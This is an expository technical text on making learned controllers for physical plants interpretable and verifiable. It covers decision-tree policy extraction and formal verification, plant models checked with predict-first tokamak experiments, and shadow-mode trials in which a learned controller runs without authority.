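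The obvious way to obtain a tree is behaviour cloning from recordings of the network. But the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem in a method called VIPER, which repeats five steps:

1. Run the current tree in a simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
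2. Look up which action the network would take in each of those states.
3. Add these states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the tree that performed best.

The first three steps come from an earlier method, DAgger, which treats all states alike. VIPER adds the weights:

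weight(s) = Q(s, a*) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the controller takes action a in state s and the network selects every action after that, a* is the action the network selects in state s, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce the total reward and close to zero where the choice of action hardly matters.

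Suppose the tank's only commands are −1, 0 and 1, and the planner's penalty (x + 0.5u)² + 0.25u² stands in for lost reward. At x = 1, the best command has a penalty of 0.5 and the worst 2.5, so the weight is 2. At x = 0.1, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.61, so the weight is 0.6. If both levels occur equally often in the data, the tree-fitting program will therefore receive the one at the edge more than three times as often as the one near the set point.

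Bastani and colleagues use a constructed example to show why judging an imitator by how often it agrees with its teacher can mislead. The teacher walks left along a corridor and goes through a door at the end, where it collects a reward. An imitator that always goes left matches the teacher at every step except the last, so it misses the door and gets no reward. Another imitator always goes right and disagrees with the teacher at every step, but it finds a reward almost as large at the other end.

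"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound on how much reward a weighted imitator loses. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as the imitator is accurate in critical states, while the earlier bound for DAgger can grow with the square of that number. The proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so the bound motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee anything about the trees that VIPER produces.

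The weights made the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the image, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Harder tasks need larger trees. To control the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER used a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still scored about 4% less than the network. A person cannot usefully read a tree that large, although software may still be able to analyse it.

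### The error in the toy Pong tree

Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. They trained a 600-neuron network to play it and extracted a 31-node tree from the network. Both played perfectly in tests.

To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers considered every state in which the ball is in the upper half of the box and moving down at or above a minimum speed. If the paddle always sends the ball back up within 40 steps, the same argument applies to the next descent, so the proof covers a game of any length. The game's rules and the tree both consist of linear formulas that apply in different regions, so the researchers could write the claim as a logical formula and give it to Z3, a general-purpose solver.

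Z3 found a counterexample in under five seconds. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found that they could fix the problem either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree's original choice was poor, or by lengthening the paddle slightly. After either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses.

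VIPER introduced this error, which the original network did not make. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the error to the network. The proof also covers only the repaired tree, and the network may have its own undiscovered errors. Neither problem matters if the tree replaces the network, because the proof then applies to the controller that runs.

A tree can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. A network and the tree extracted from it both kept the pole up throughout their tests, but neither was stable in the sense of bringing the system to rest at the target, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore used a conventional optimal controller as the teacher instead and fitted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf.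 Using an approximate equation for the system's motion, they proved that this tree is stable in a small region around the target.

### Limits on verifying trees

Trees can be quick to check. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed in under three seconds per state how far the state can change before the action changes. On a network trained for the same game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds at four states and did not finish within an hour at the fifth. Network verifiers have improved a lot since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

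But a closed loop can be hard to verify even when its controller is a simple decision tree. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that safety over unlimited time is undecidable for tree-controlled plants, even if the command alone determines how fast each state variable changes. A tree and such a plant can together imitate any computer program, so a general method for predicting whether they ever reach an unsafe state could also predict whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

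When the question covers only a limited time, a program can always find the answer for these simple plants, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Using a network as the controller doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a network-controlled system can also imitate any program. Proofs that cover unlimited time are still possible in particular cases, including toy Pong and the tank.

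Schilling and colleagues' tool uses reachability analysis and splits a set of states when it straddles one of the tree's thresholds. In the five-node tank tree, for example, levels between 0.4 and 0.7 fall on both sides of the test at 0.5. For the lower part, the tree gives no command, which leads to levels between 0.3 and 0.6. For the upper part, it gives the command to drain, which leads to levels between −0.1 and 0.3. The tool must then follow both sets.

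Such jumps put the tree at a disadvantage to most networks, which issue similar commands in similar states. In the worst case, every set splits at every step into as many pieces as the tree has leaves. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of splits affected the difficulty more than the tree's size did.

The largest example was a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a tree of 177 nodes fitted to 500 recorded commands from a network. The tool proved that the quadrotor stays in a safe corridor and reaches its goal, including the motion between commands. The paper gives two times for this proof, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. Earlier researchers had verified the original network by dividing the starting region into 16 parts, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each. The tool also proved that a small tree balances the cart-pole forever, but a first attempt to verify a controller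 that starts with the pole hanging down failed.

### Forecasting the next few actions

An operator who has to approve a recommended action may care less about the controller's general rule than about what it will do next. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a tree of the controller's likely future actions from the present state. Each node shows an action, the probability that the controller will reach that node and an estimate of the future reward.

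The program starts perhaps 2,000 simulated copies of the plant in the current state and applies the network's action to all of them. Random events then lead the copies to different states. The program groups them by the action the network would take next, starting with the most common action. If the network would take a rare action in some copies, the program can assign them to an existing group whose action would lose little reward in their state. It adds groups until the total reward lost through these reassignments is small enough or the tree reaches its width limit, then repeats the process for each group. A branch ends when it contains too few copies for a reliable forecast.

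Mern and colleagues tested this in a simulated epidemic where the controller chooses the order in which cities start vaccination. The trees showed that the network prioritised cities with many people still susceptible over those with the most infections, which a planner could miss when looking at a single recommendation.

An operator can also require the network to choose only among actions on the tree's next branches. The real sequence of actions must then follow a path in the tree, although the estimated probabilities may still be wrong. In the vaccine task, this restriction lowered performance by 1.6%. Mern and colleagues also ran the task with LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one state, and performance dropped by 23%. In a small grid world where one move in ten randomly failed to go as intended, the tree restriction lowered performance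 by 4.4%. It caused no loss when every move went as intended.

The forecast depends on the simulator as much as on the network. If a customer's demand varies more than the simulator allows, the level may reach states for which the tree has no suitable action, and an operator who insists on following the forecast could make matters worse.

### Learning a formula or program directly

Engineers can also skip the network and search for a readable controller from the start. Hein, Limmer and Runkler did this at Siemens with genetic programming (*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, combines parts of the better ones and discards the worse ones. They scored each formula on a model of the plant learned from recorded data, so the search required no experiments on the plant.

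For a simulated cart-pole, one of the formulas was

u = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position and the dots mark their rates of change. A standard design method from control theory gave 38.8θ + 10.1θ̇ + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ̇. The learned formula is gentler, but both weight the angle between three and four times as heavily as its rate of change. An engineer can make such a comparison in a minute, whereas a network's weights offer nothing similar to compare.

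The formulas also performed well. The table shows average penalties over ten runs, where lower is better. PID and the standard linear method each have a single hand-built design.

| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the actual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned formula | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Neural network | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Standard linear design | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID | 2.03 | 3.04 |
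| Planner that optimises every action | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The planner did by far the best on the learned model and the worst of these five on the actual simulation, presumably because it exploited the model's errors. The formula had less freedom to exploit them. But the difference between the formula and the network is small, and cart-pole is an easy task on which linear controllers already work.

Hein and colleagues then had a person balance a real cart-pole with a game pad and used about 17,000 recorded steps to find a formula for it. Their first attempt balanced the pole. Part of this formula is

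θ₉ / (0.65 + θ̇₈)

where the subscripts count steps into the past. If the pole's angular velocity eight steps ago was close to −0.65, the denominator is close to zero and the command can become enormous. A few successful trials might never reveal this, but a reader can see it at once and check whether the pole can move that way.

Some tasks need different rules in different situations, which a program can express more naturally than a single formula. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) have a language model write controllers as short Python programs. Each prompt contains two of the best programs so far and an instruction to improve on them. A simulator scores the new programs, and the best ones enter later prompts. One run tries about 10,000 programs. The language model is a black box, but it is not used once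 the controller is running.

In one task, the controller must swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program has only a few lines. When the pendulum is more than 0.5 radians from upright, the program runs the motor at full strength in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which adds energy with every swing. Closer to upright, it switches to a linear rule based on the angle and its rate of change. An engineer can change the 0.5 threshold and know which situations the change will affect.

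Readable programs can still exploit a poorly chosen reward. Bosio and Mueller had to adjust the reward by trial and error, and even with the best version, the search also often produced programs that kept the pendulum spinning. Reading the code helps an engineer notice such behaviour but does not prevent the search from producing it.

### Feature attribution

When the network remains the controller and no simple surrogate is accurate enough, engineers can at least measure how much each input affects its commands. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues use three methods to measure this for a network that controls three 30-kilowatt air compressors at a tool factory. The network's inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds and the present output of each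 compressor.

The simplest surrogate is a plot of the network's command against the forecast, with the pressure held fixed. At lower pressures, as an engineer would expect, the command for compressed air rose with the forecast and jumped where the network switched on another compressor.

The second method computes how strongly the command responds to a small change in each input, ignores the direction of the response and averages the result over 800 random states. In the tank, the two-neuron network has a slope of 1.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other, for an average of 1. The formula u = −x also scores 1, as does u = x, which would keep filling a tank that is already too full. The score ranks inputs by influence but can't show whether the controller uses them correctly.

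The third method, SHAP, divides the difference between a command and a baseline among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures each one's effect on the output, and averages over all possible orders. The contributions have signs, so SHAP would distinguish u = −x from u = x. However, different rules can have the same attributions. Suppose a controller opens a valve fully only if the pressure is low and demand is high. Whichever input is added second gets all the credit, so each gets 0.5 on average. A controller that opens the valve by half for each condition has the same attributions when both hold, but it acts differently when only one does.

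Bezold and colleagues found that pressure mattered most in all their setups, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. With three compressors and a 15-second forecast, SHAP ranked one compressor's output above the forecast, while the second method ranked it below. For a policy trained for only five rounds, SHAP ranked the same compressor's output first, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. If so, plausible attributions add little evidence that a policy is good, although implausible ones can still be a useful warning.

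The network used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, mainly by keeping the average pressure lower. This figure comes from one representative day of recorded demand, and the network has not yet run the real compressors. The published reward penalises pressure above the target but not below it, so engineers would also have to check that the lower pressure is always enough for the factory's tools, which they cannot determine from the attributions.

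### The dispute over interpretability

Hein and colleagues favour readable controllers because nobody can test every input to a complex plant, so some bad commands will go unnoticed unless an expert can inspect the rule. They also expect experts to be more willing to deploy a rule they understand. Bosio and Mueller add that after a failure, engineers must be able to find the part that caused it and change that part with a clear idea of the consequences. For critical systems, they would not allow black boxes in the running controller.

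*Trust in AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that looking inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. It is unnecessary because anyone who can run the system at will on any input can measure its behaviour directly, and doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. It is insufficient because reading a complicated program seldom reveals everything it will do, which is why software engineers also test their code. A weak readable model can also deserve less trust than a strong opaque one. The paper concedes that testing alone can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data required and help when nobody has fully specified what the system should do.

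The toy Pong result gives each side some support. The tree played perfectly in tests despite its error, so observing its behaviour was not enough in this case. Bastani and colleagues found the error with a solver rather than by reading the tree's 31 nodes. This required a tree that software could analyse, whether or not a person could read it. Readability helped them afterwards to understand the counterexample and repair the tree. If they had kept the network, this particular error would not have occurred.

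A readable controller can do the job for the tank and the cart-pole, so an engineer who chose a network for either would take on extra verification work for little or no benefit. For the half-cheetah, the surrogate has 9,757 nodes and is as hard to follow as the network, so neither option is readable.

The two sides also disagree about how readability affects people. If readability matters because it helps people foresee what a controller will do, people who have seen an explanation should predict the controller's commands in new situations better than people who have spent the same time watching it run. An experiment could test this by comparing both groups' predictions with the network's real commands, especially near the plant's limits. The studies described above did not measure this. Hein and colleagues assumed that short formulas and rules are readable and searched for good ones. Mern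 and colleagues count predictability as part of interpretability, but they measured how well their trees performed, not how well people could predict using them. Bezold and colleagues judged for themselves whether the attributions were plausible.

Such an experiment would also have to separate a clear explanation from an accurate one. Someone who has learned the tank's behaviour from u = −x would predict a command of 1 at x = −1, where the network issues 0.8. Someone who has watched the network refill a low tank a few times might get closer. Both would probably fail to predict that the other network drains the tank at the bottom of the range, which is the most important command to predict correctly.

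## Models that predict how the plant will respond

A plant model predicts how the plant will respond to commands. The tank's equation, x⁺ = x + 0.5u + w, is one, and every test and proof of the tank's controller has relied on it. Engineers can also use a plant model to check what a learned policy is about to do. They start the model in the plant's present state, let the policy control it, and plot the predicted commands and states. For the two-neuron network at x = −1 with no disturbance, the plot would show commands of 0.8, 0.48 and 0.288 and levels of −0.6, −0.36 and −0.216.

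An operator can judge this plan without understanding the network. If the policy planned to drain a tank already at the bottom of its range, the plot would show the level falling further, and the operator could stop the policy before it moved any water. But the plot is only as accurate as the plant model, so engineers need to know when the model is reliable.

### Predicting before the experiment

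Suppose the tank's pump can't change the level by more than 0.3 decimetres per step, and the model doesn't include this limit. In normal operation the level stays between −0.25 and 0.167, so the commands never exceed 0.2 in size and the pump never reaches its limit. The model therefore fits recordings of normal operation perfectly. If an engineer starts the tank at x = 1, the network's command is −1.2. The model predicts a next level between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the disturbance, but the real level will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

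If the engineer wrote the prediction down before the run, the result shows that the model is wrong. An engineer who fits the model afterwards can match a level of 0.7 either by adding a limit to the pump or by halving the pump's strength at every command. Both versions fit this run, but starting from x = 0.5 without any disturbance, one predicts a level of 0.2 and the other 0.35.

Fusion researchers call an experiment "predict-first" when they make the prediction before running it. This is a stronger test than fitting the model afterwards, because nobody can adjust the model, drop a run that disagrees with it or change the measure of success after seeing the result. The prediction also has to be narrow enough to fail. A forecast that the level would stay between −1 and 1 would have been correct with either pump. The conditions have to be new as well, because another month of normal operation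 would not have revealed the pump's limit.

### Physics-based, learned and mixed models

A physics-based model consists of equations for known mechanisms, with constants that engineers measure or fit. Solarserver's *Digitaler Zwilling steigert Methanol-Ausbeute aus Hüttengasen um 39 Prozent* (2026) describes one for a small German plant that makes methanol from steelworks gases. Researchers at the Fraunhofer ISE institute combined equations for the chemical reactions with a detailed model of the equipment and adjusted both to operating data. An optimisation program then proposed new settings, including changes to the reactor's inlet temperature and the amount of hydrogen mixed in. When the researchers applied these, methanol production rose by 39%.

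A purely learned model has no built-in physics and learns how the plant responds entirely from data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes one trained on about 18,000 experiments, or "shots", at DIII-D, an American tokamak. Each shot provided about four seconds of data at 20-millisecond intervals, for a total of roughly 3.6 million time steps across all shots.

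A grey-box model combines physics with learned parts. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained one on only 311 shots. Comparing that number with the DIII-D model's does not precisely measure the value of including physics, because the DIII-D model covers more than the shutdown phase and predicts different quantities on a different machine.

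| Model | Data needed | Readability | Outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Little, mainly to set constants | Each term has a meaning | Reliable while the same mechanisms dominate |
| Purely learned | Much | Low | No particular reason to expect accuracy |
| Grey-box | Less than purely learned | Equations readable, learned parts not | Depends on how much the learned parts contribute |

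Physics-based models can take hours to compute, and they are wrong wherever an important mechanism is missing or poorly understood. Purely learned models are fast, but *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026) notes that most learned surrogates for chemical process models cover only a narrow range of substances and operating conditions.

### The TCV shutdown experiments

TCV is a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. At the end of each shot, its operators reduce the plasma current in a phase called the rampdown, which often pushes the plasma towards instability. An unstable plasma can disrupt, meaning it collapses suddenly and may damage the machine. The risk increases with performance. At JET, a large tokamak in England, a 15% increase in current raised the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

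Wang and colleagues wanted to shut down high-performance plasmas, which have high pressure and a density close to the stability limit. Of their 311 training shots, only five came from anywhere near this regime, and none of the five had a complete rampdown. The core of their model is an equation for the plasma's stored energy W:

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating − radiation

The confinement time τ is how long the plasma holds its heat. A formula with fitted constants gives τ, and a neural network can adjust it by at most 25% in either direction. Other networks estimate the radiation and the heating produced by the plasma's own current. A similar equation tracks the density.

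The researchers tested the model on 131 further shots, then refined its confinement formulas using 44 shots at lower currents. They had too few of these to hold any back for testing, so the experiments on the tokamak were the first real check of the refined model in the regime that mattered.

The model could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor, which made reinforcement learning practical. The policy's only input was time, so training produced a fixed schedule for the current, the plasma's shape and the power of the heating beams. The goal was to reach a current of 40 kA and an energy of 0.5 kilojoules (kJ) as quickly as possible. Training penalised a schedule whenever the simulated probability of exceeding a limit rose above 5%.

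Engineers then programmed the schedule by hand into TCV's existing control system. The learned policy never controlled the plasma in real time, and people could examine the whole plan beforehand. Wang and colleagues found the plans simple enough that a human expert with the same simulator might have produced similar ones.

| Shots | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Existing rampdown from 140 kA | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
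| 81635 | First optimised plan | Reached the target, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Debugging | Spent on a software fault |
| 81751 | Optimised plan, fault fixed | Disrupted when vertical control failed |
| 81830 | New plan that allows for position errors | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82875, 82876 | Retrained model and new plans | Both ended below 40 kA |
| 82877, 82878 | Plans for 170 kA | Both ended below 40 kA |

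In shot 81635, the plasma didn't follow its planned position and shape. The team traced this to an old term in the control software that divided by the square of the plasma current. The term quadruples each time the current halves, so it does the most harm during a rampdown. The plant model didn't include this fault, so simulation would not have exposed it.

The plan for shot 81751 would have kept the plasma stable enough at exactly the planned distance from the inner wall, but a small deviation made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Wang and colleagues then added random errors in this distance to the training. The new plans kept the plasma wider and therefore closer to the outer wall, which probably helped to steady it. Shot 82875 had similar position errors without the sudden loss of stability.

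The team retrained the model and redesigned the plans after four of the shots, using less than ten hours of computing. The plans became faster. Early ones first held the current steady to avoid the density limit, while the plan for shot 82876 lowered the current immediately.

Wang and colleagues compared the new shots with earlier practice, using the five high-performance shots in their database as a control group. Energy at the end of the new shots was significantly lower in a rank test (p = 0.0025 without the two debugging shots and 0.0020 with them). For current, the p-value was 0.024 without the debugging shots but 0.12 with them, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

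The team urges caution because the samples are small and tokamaks change over time, for example as the condition of the walls changes. It also made some choices after the trials had begun. It excluded two debugging shots, a decision nobody could have planned, and for shot 81830 it counted the lowest current reached, because another software fault had made the current jump at the very end.

The 170 kA test avoided much of this problem because the model made its predictions beforehand, giving a range of likely values for energy, density and other quantities over time. The database contained no rampdowns from high-performance plasmas at this current, which was about 20% above the earlier shots. In shot 82878, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted ranges. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, and the plasma lost its better confinement earlier than expected.

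Shot 82877 was further from the predictions because a heating beam lost power and a magnetic instability was already present at the start. The plan still succeeded in avoiding a disruption, but the shot is weaker evidence for the model, which included neither event. Two successes in two attempts also leave the failure rate very uncertain. The formula for clean test records gives an upper bound of about 78% at 95% confidence.

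### Evonik's models in live chemical plants

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses grey-box models at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), an article in Evonik's magazine Elements, Christoph Bauer describes how the engineers built them. They started with physics-based simulations and checked these against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained networks to reproduce the results, which cut the calculation time from hours to seconds.

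Evonik's networks imitate a physics simulation, whereas those in the TCV model use measurements to correct physical equations. Imitating a simulation lets Evonik's networks cover conditions never recorded at the plant. But if a network is within 1% of the simulation and the simulation is within 5% of the plant, the network could be off by about 6%. Training it on more simulations can remove only the 1% error, because simulations add no new evidence about the plant.

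One application is the distillation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. Operators usually use extra steam as a safety margin to keep the product pure enough. A dashboard now recommends more efficient settings, and the operators decide whether to adopt them. Average daily steam consumption fell by 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specifications, according to a report in the trade magazine Chemical Processing (2026) on a paper that Evonik's researchers published in October. Evonik is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically.

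A before-and-after comparison like this can show that steam use fell without a noticeable loss of quality, but it can't by itself show that the dashboard caused the reduction. The feedstock, weather, equipment or amount produced may have changed at the same time. Elements also mentions that energy prices had risen sharply, so operators may have tried harder to save steam even without the dashboard.

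Chemical Processing reports a fall in daily steam use, whereas Elements reports a fall of around 6% in specific use, the steam needed per unit of product. Daily use can fall simply because a plant makes less product. If a plant goes from using 100 tonnes of steam a day to make 50 tonnes of product to using 94 tonnes to make 47, its daily use falls by 6%, but it still needs two tonnes of steam per tonne of product.

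Engineers could get better evidence by switching the dashboard on and off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing steam per tonne at similar feedstock and production rates. If that is impractical, they can fit a model to the earlier period and use it to predict how much steam the plant would have needed later without the dashboard. They should choose the model and the measure in advance. In a separate pilot in Singapore, Evonik and Imubit, a supplier of industrial AI, plan to set up performance baselines while they develop purely data-driven models that will only inform operators (Evonik and Imubit, 2026).

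Fusion experiments often rely on historical comparisons too, because machine time is scarce. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes a two-hour session at DIII-D to try settings that were expected to delay tearing instabilities, which damage the plasma's magnetic structure. The instabilities appeared after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds in similar past experiments. The difference is large, but the researchers couldn't control the conditions of the past experiments.

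### Marking where a model is reliable

A model can have a low average error and still fail in one region of operating conditions. If its error were 10% in 306 rampdowns and 100% in the other five, the average would be only 11.4%. Engineers therefore divide the conditions into regions, hold back some data from each and calculate the errors separately. Where they have too little data for this, as Wang and colleagues did at high performance, they can treat the region as untested until they have run predict-first experiments there.

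Ensembles help engineers identify conditions where training data are scarce. An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train on the same task, for example with different initial weights or different samples of the data. The models usually agree where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out where data are scarce, so engineers can exclude conditions in which the spread is too large. The DIII-D researchers tested their policies on an ensemble because testing on the tokamak itself would have been too expensive.

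Agreement between the models can also mislead. If every model in an ensemble for the tank assumes that the pump has no limit, they will all wrongly predict a level near 0.4 after a command of −1.2 at x = 1. Engineers should check on held-back data whether a large spread accompanies large errors.

Krishnan and Deka (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, look for a region of controller settings in which predictions are accurate. A Koopman model describes nonlinear behaviour with linear equations by tracking suitable functions of the state. For the tank, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Without disturbances, the two-neuron network gives

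p⁺ = 0.4p and q⁺ = 0.6q

Both equations are linear, even though the loop responds differently to high and low levels, and the level equals p − q. If the network's weights were a and b instead of 1.2 and 0.8, the factors would be 1 − 0.5a and 1 − 0.5b, provided neither weight exceeds 2, so one model covers a family of controllers. Most nonlinear plants have no exact linear description with a finite number of functions, so Krishnan and Deka train neural networks to find an approximate one for each setting.

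They then search for what they call the deployment region:

1. Train a first model on random controller settings from the whole permitted range.
2. Simulate the closed loop for a new random sample of settings, starting from a fixed set of states. A setting passes if the largest prediction error over 12 steps is at most 15% and the plant stays within its operating limits.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape around the settings that passed, sample new settings inside it, and shrink the shape around those that pass. Repeat until it stops shrinking noticeably or enough settings pass.
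4. Train a final model on settings from this shape and test it on 1,500 new ones. If at least 95% pass, accept the region. Otherwise, shrink it and test again.

On six simulated systems, the average of the largest errors was between 2.4% and 7.8%. The two-jointed robot arm needed a looser limit of 20% because the procedure failed to settle on a region at 15%. A competing model that used the same functions for every controller was more accurate on the two simplest systems, but its average error on the cart-pole was 135%.

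The region covers only controller settings, so it doesn't help if a disturbance pushes the plant far from the states in the test. A setting inside the region can also make the plant unstable, since a model may predict an unstable loop accurately. Krishnan and Deka acknowledge that they have no guarantee for untested settings and that the convex shape is an assumption. Their procedure also needs thousands of runs of the true closed loop, which they obtained from a simulator. That many runs would rarely be possible on a real plant, and replacing them with simulations brings back the simulation gap.

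### How a policy exploits model errors

Even if 95% of randomly chosen settings pass, the one an optimisation program chooses may be less reliable. The program looks for the best predicted result, and the model's errors can make a poor setting look good.

Suppose ten plans all have a true cost of 1, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.85 on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 0.68, although every plan's true cost is still 1. If the true costs differ, the program may choose a worse plan because the model underestimates its cost. This probably happened to the planner in Hein and colleagues' cart-pole comparison.

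Shot 81751 at TCV is a related case. The optimised plan looked good because training didn't allow for any error in the plasma's distance from the wall. When Wang and colleagues included this error, the optimisation produced a different and more robust plan, though they didn't show that it had favoured the first plan because the error was missing.

To remedy this, they varied uncertain quantities at random during training, so that a plan had to work in many versions of the model. Besides the position errors, they varied the plasma's starting state, its confinement and how much energy it radiated. They based some of the ranges on past data and chose others by judgement, sometimes after an experiment had exposed a problem. They did not include the loss of a heating beam.

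An ensemble lets engineers choose between plans more cautiously. If three models estimate the cost of plan A as 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and the cost of plan B as 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, plan B has the lower average, but its estimates vary much more. Engineers can compare the plans by their worst estimates, which favours plan A, or add a penalty for disagreement between the models, which also favours plan A if the penalty is large enough.

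Restricting the search also helps, because it leaves the program fewer errors to exploit. Krishnan and Deka's program adjusts at most six controller settings and must stay inside the deployment region. The controllers it selected stabilised all six systems from the starting states tested. Similarly, the TCV model limits the network's correction to 25%, which restricts how far the network can distort the predicted confinement.

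After choosing a plan, engineers can evaluate it on a second model that they didn't use in the search. In the example with ten plans, an independent estimate of the winner's cost would average 1, the true value. But if both models omit the same mechanism, such as the pump's limit, they will have the same error.

Data from the plant can correct such shared mistakes. The optimised policy often takes the plant to states that earlier recordings didn't cover, so a trial run provides the data the model most lacks. Engineers can then retrain the model and optimise again, as Wang and colleagues did between shots. The plant must be able to survive a failed trial, though. TCV could tolerate several disruptions while the team improved its plans, but the risk is unacceptable in larger tokamaks with much higher currents and stored energy.

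## Running the controller without giving it authority

In shadow mode, the learned controller reads the plant's sensors and computes a command at every step, but the existing controller still runs the plant. Engineers compare the two sets of commands. In advisory mode, the learned controller recommends commands and a person decides whether to carry them out. In both modes, the inputs come from the plant instead of a simulator, and the learned controller can't move a valve on its own.

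### How shadow mode works

A typical shadow trial has five steps:

1. Engineers connect the learned controller to the live sensors and block its path to the actuators.
2. At each control step, a program records the sensor readings, the learned controller's command, the command that the plant actually received and the time of each.
3. The program flags commands that break a limit, arrive too late or differ from the executed command by more than a set amount.
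4. Engineers sort the flagged steps by operating condition and likely cause, so that one faulty sensor doesn't fill the list with a thousand separate entries.
5. Engineers and operators review examples from each group and decide which of the two commands was better.

Suppose the rule u = −x runs the tank while the two-neuron network runs in shadow mode. At x = 0.5, the rule issues −0.5 and the network issues −0.6, a difference reviewers might accept as small. If the network's logged command at that level were 0.4 instead, the most likely cause would be a reversed sign in the sensor connection, because 0.4 is the network's command at x = −0.5. Simulator tests would not reveal this fault because the simulator supplies the level with the correct sign.

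*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in a hotel, where a learned controller has been shadowing 104 cooling units since 19 September 2026. Every five minutes it computes how far to open each unit's chilled-water valve. It returns the commands in less than 0.2 seconds, so delay is not a problem. In the first logs, its commands tended to rise with the room temperature, as they should. But on fan-coil units, some of which differed from anything in its training, the commands jumped between extremes. The fans in these units were also off in 23% of the records, although the historical data had listed them as always on. Ali and colleagues couldn't yet estimate any savings because an energy meter was broken.

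Bad inputs also caused problems on a small satellite whose learned controller had no authority to issue commands. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that some measurements, including the speeds of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, reached the controller in the wrong columns after launch. Some units also differed from those in the simulator. They now identify each measurement by name instead of by its position in a list, and have begun to build unit checks into the code.

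Their first logs exceeded the satellite's data allowance, so they sent down only the controller's outputs. Without the inputs, they could not reliably match the outputs to what the satellite had been doing, and they had to restore the missing data when their allowance increased. To be of much use, a shadow log must include enough data for reviewers to reconstruct the situation behind each command.

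Live timing can also expose faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares isolated tests with shadow running in experiments on software upgrades for embodied agents. Shadow running revealed an average of 17 additional cases per experimental run in which the upgraded software departed from its policy. It also revealed eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault the isolated tests missed entirely.

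### What the shadow log leaves out

The existing controller determines which states the plant visits, so the log doesn't show where the plant would have gone under the learned controller. In the following example, the tank starts at x = −1 with no disturbance. Calculating the right half of the table requires the tank's equation. On a real plant, engineers would have only the left half.

| Step | Level, u = −x in charge | Network's logged command | Level, network in charge | Network's command |
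|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.288 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.1 | −0.216 | 0.173 |

The difference matters little here, but it can hide an unstable controller. Suppose the shadow controller is u = −5x, which would push so hard that the level would swing further at each step if it were in control. While u = −x keeps the level within 0.2 of the set point, the shadow controller's logged commands never exceed 1 in size and would always push the water in the right direction, so the swings never appear in the log.

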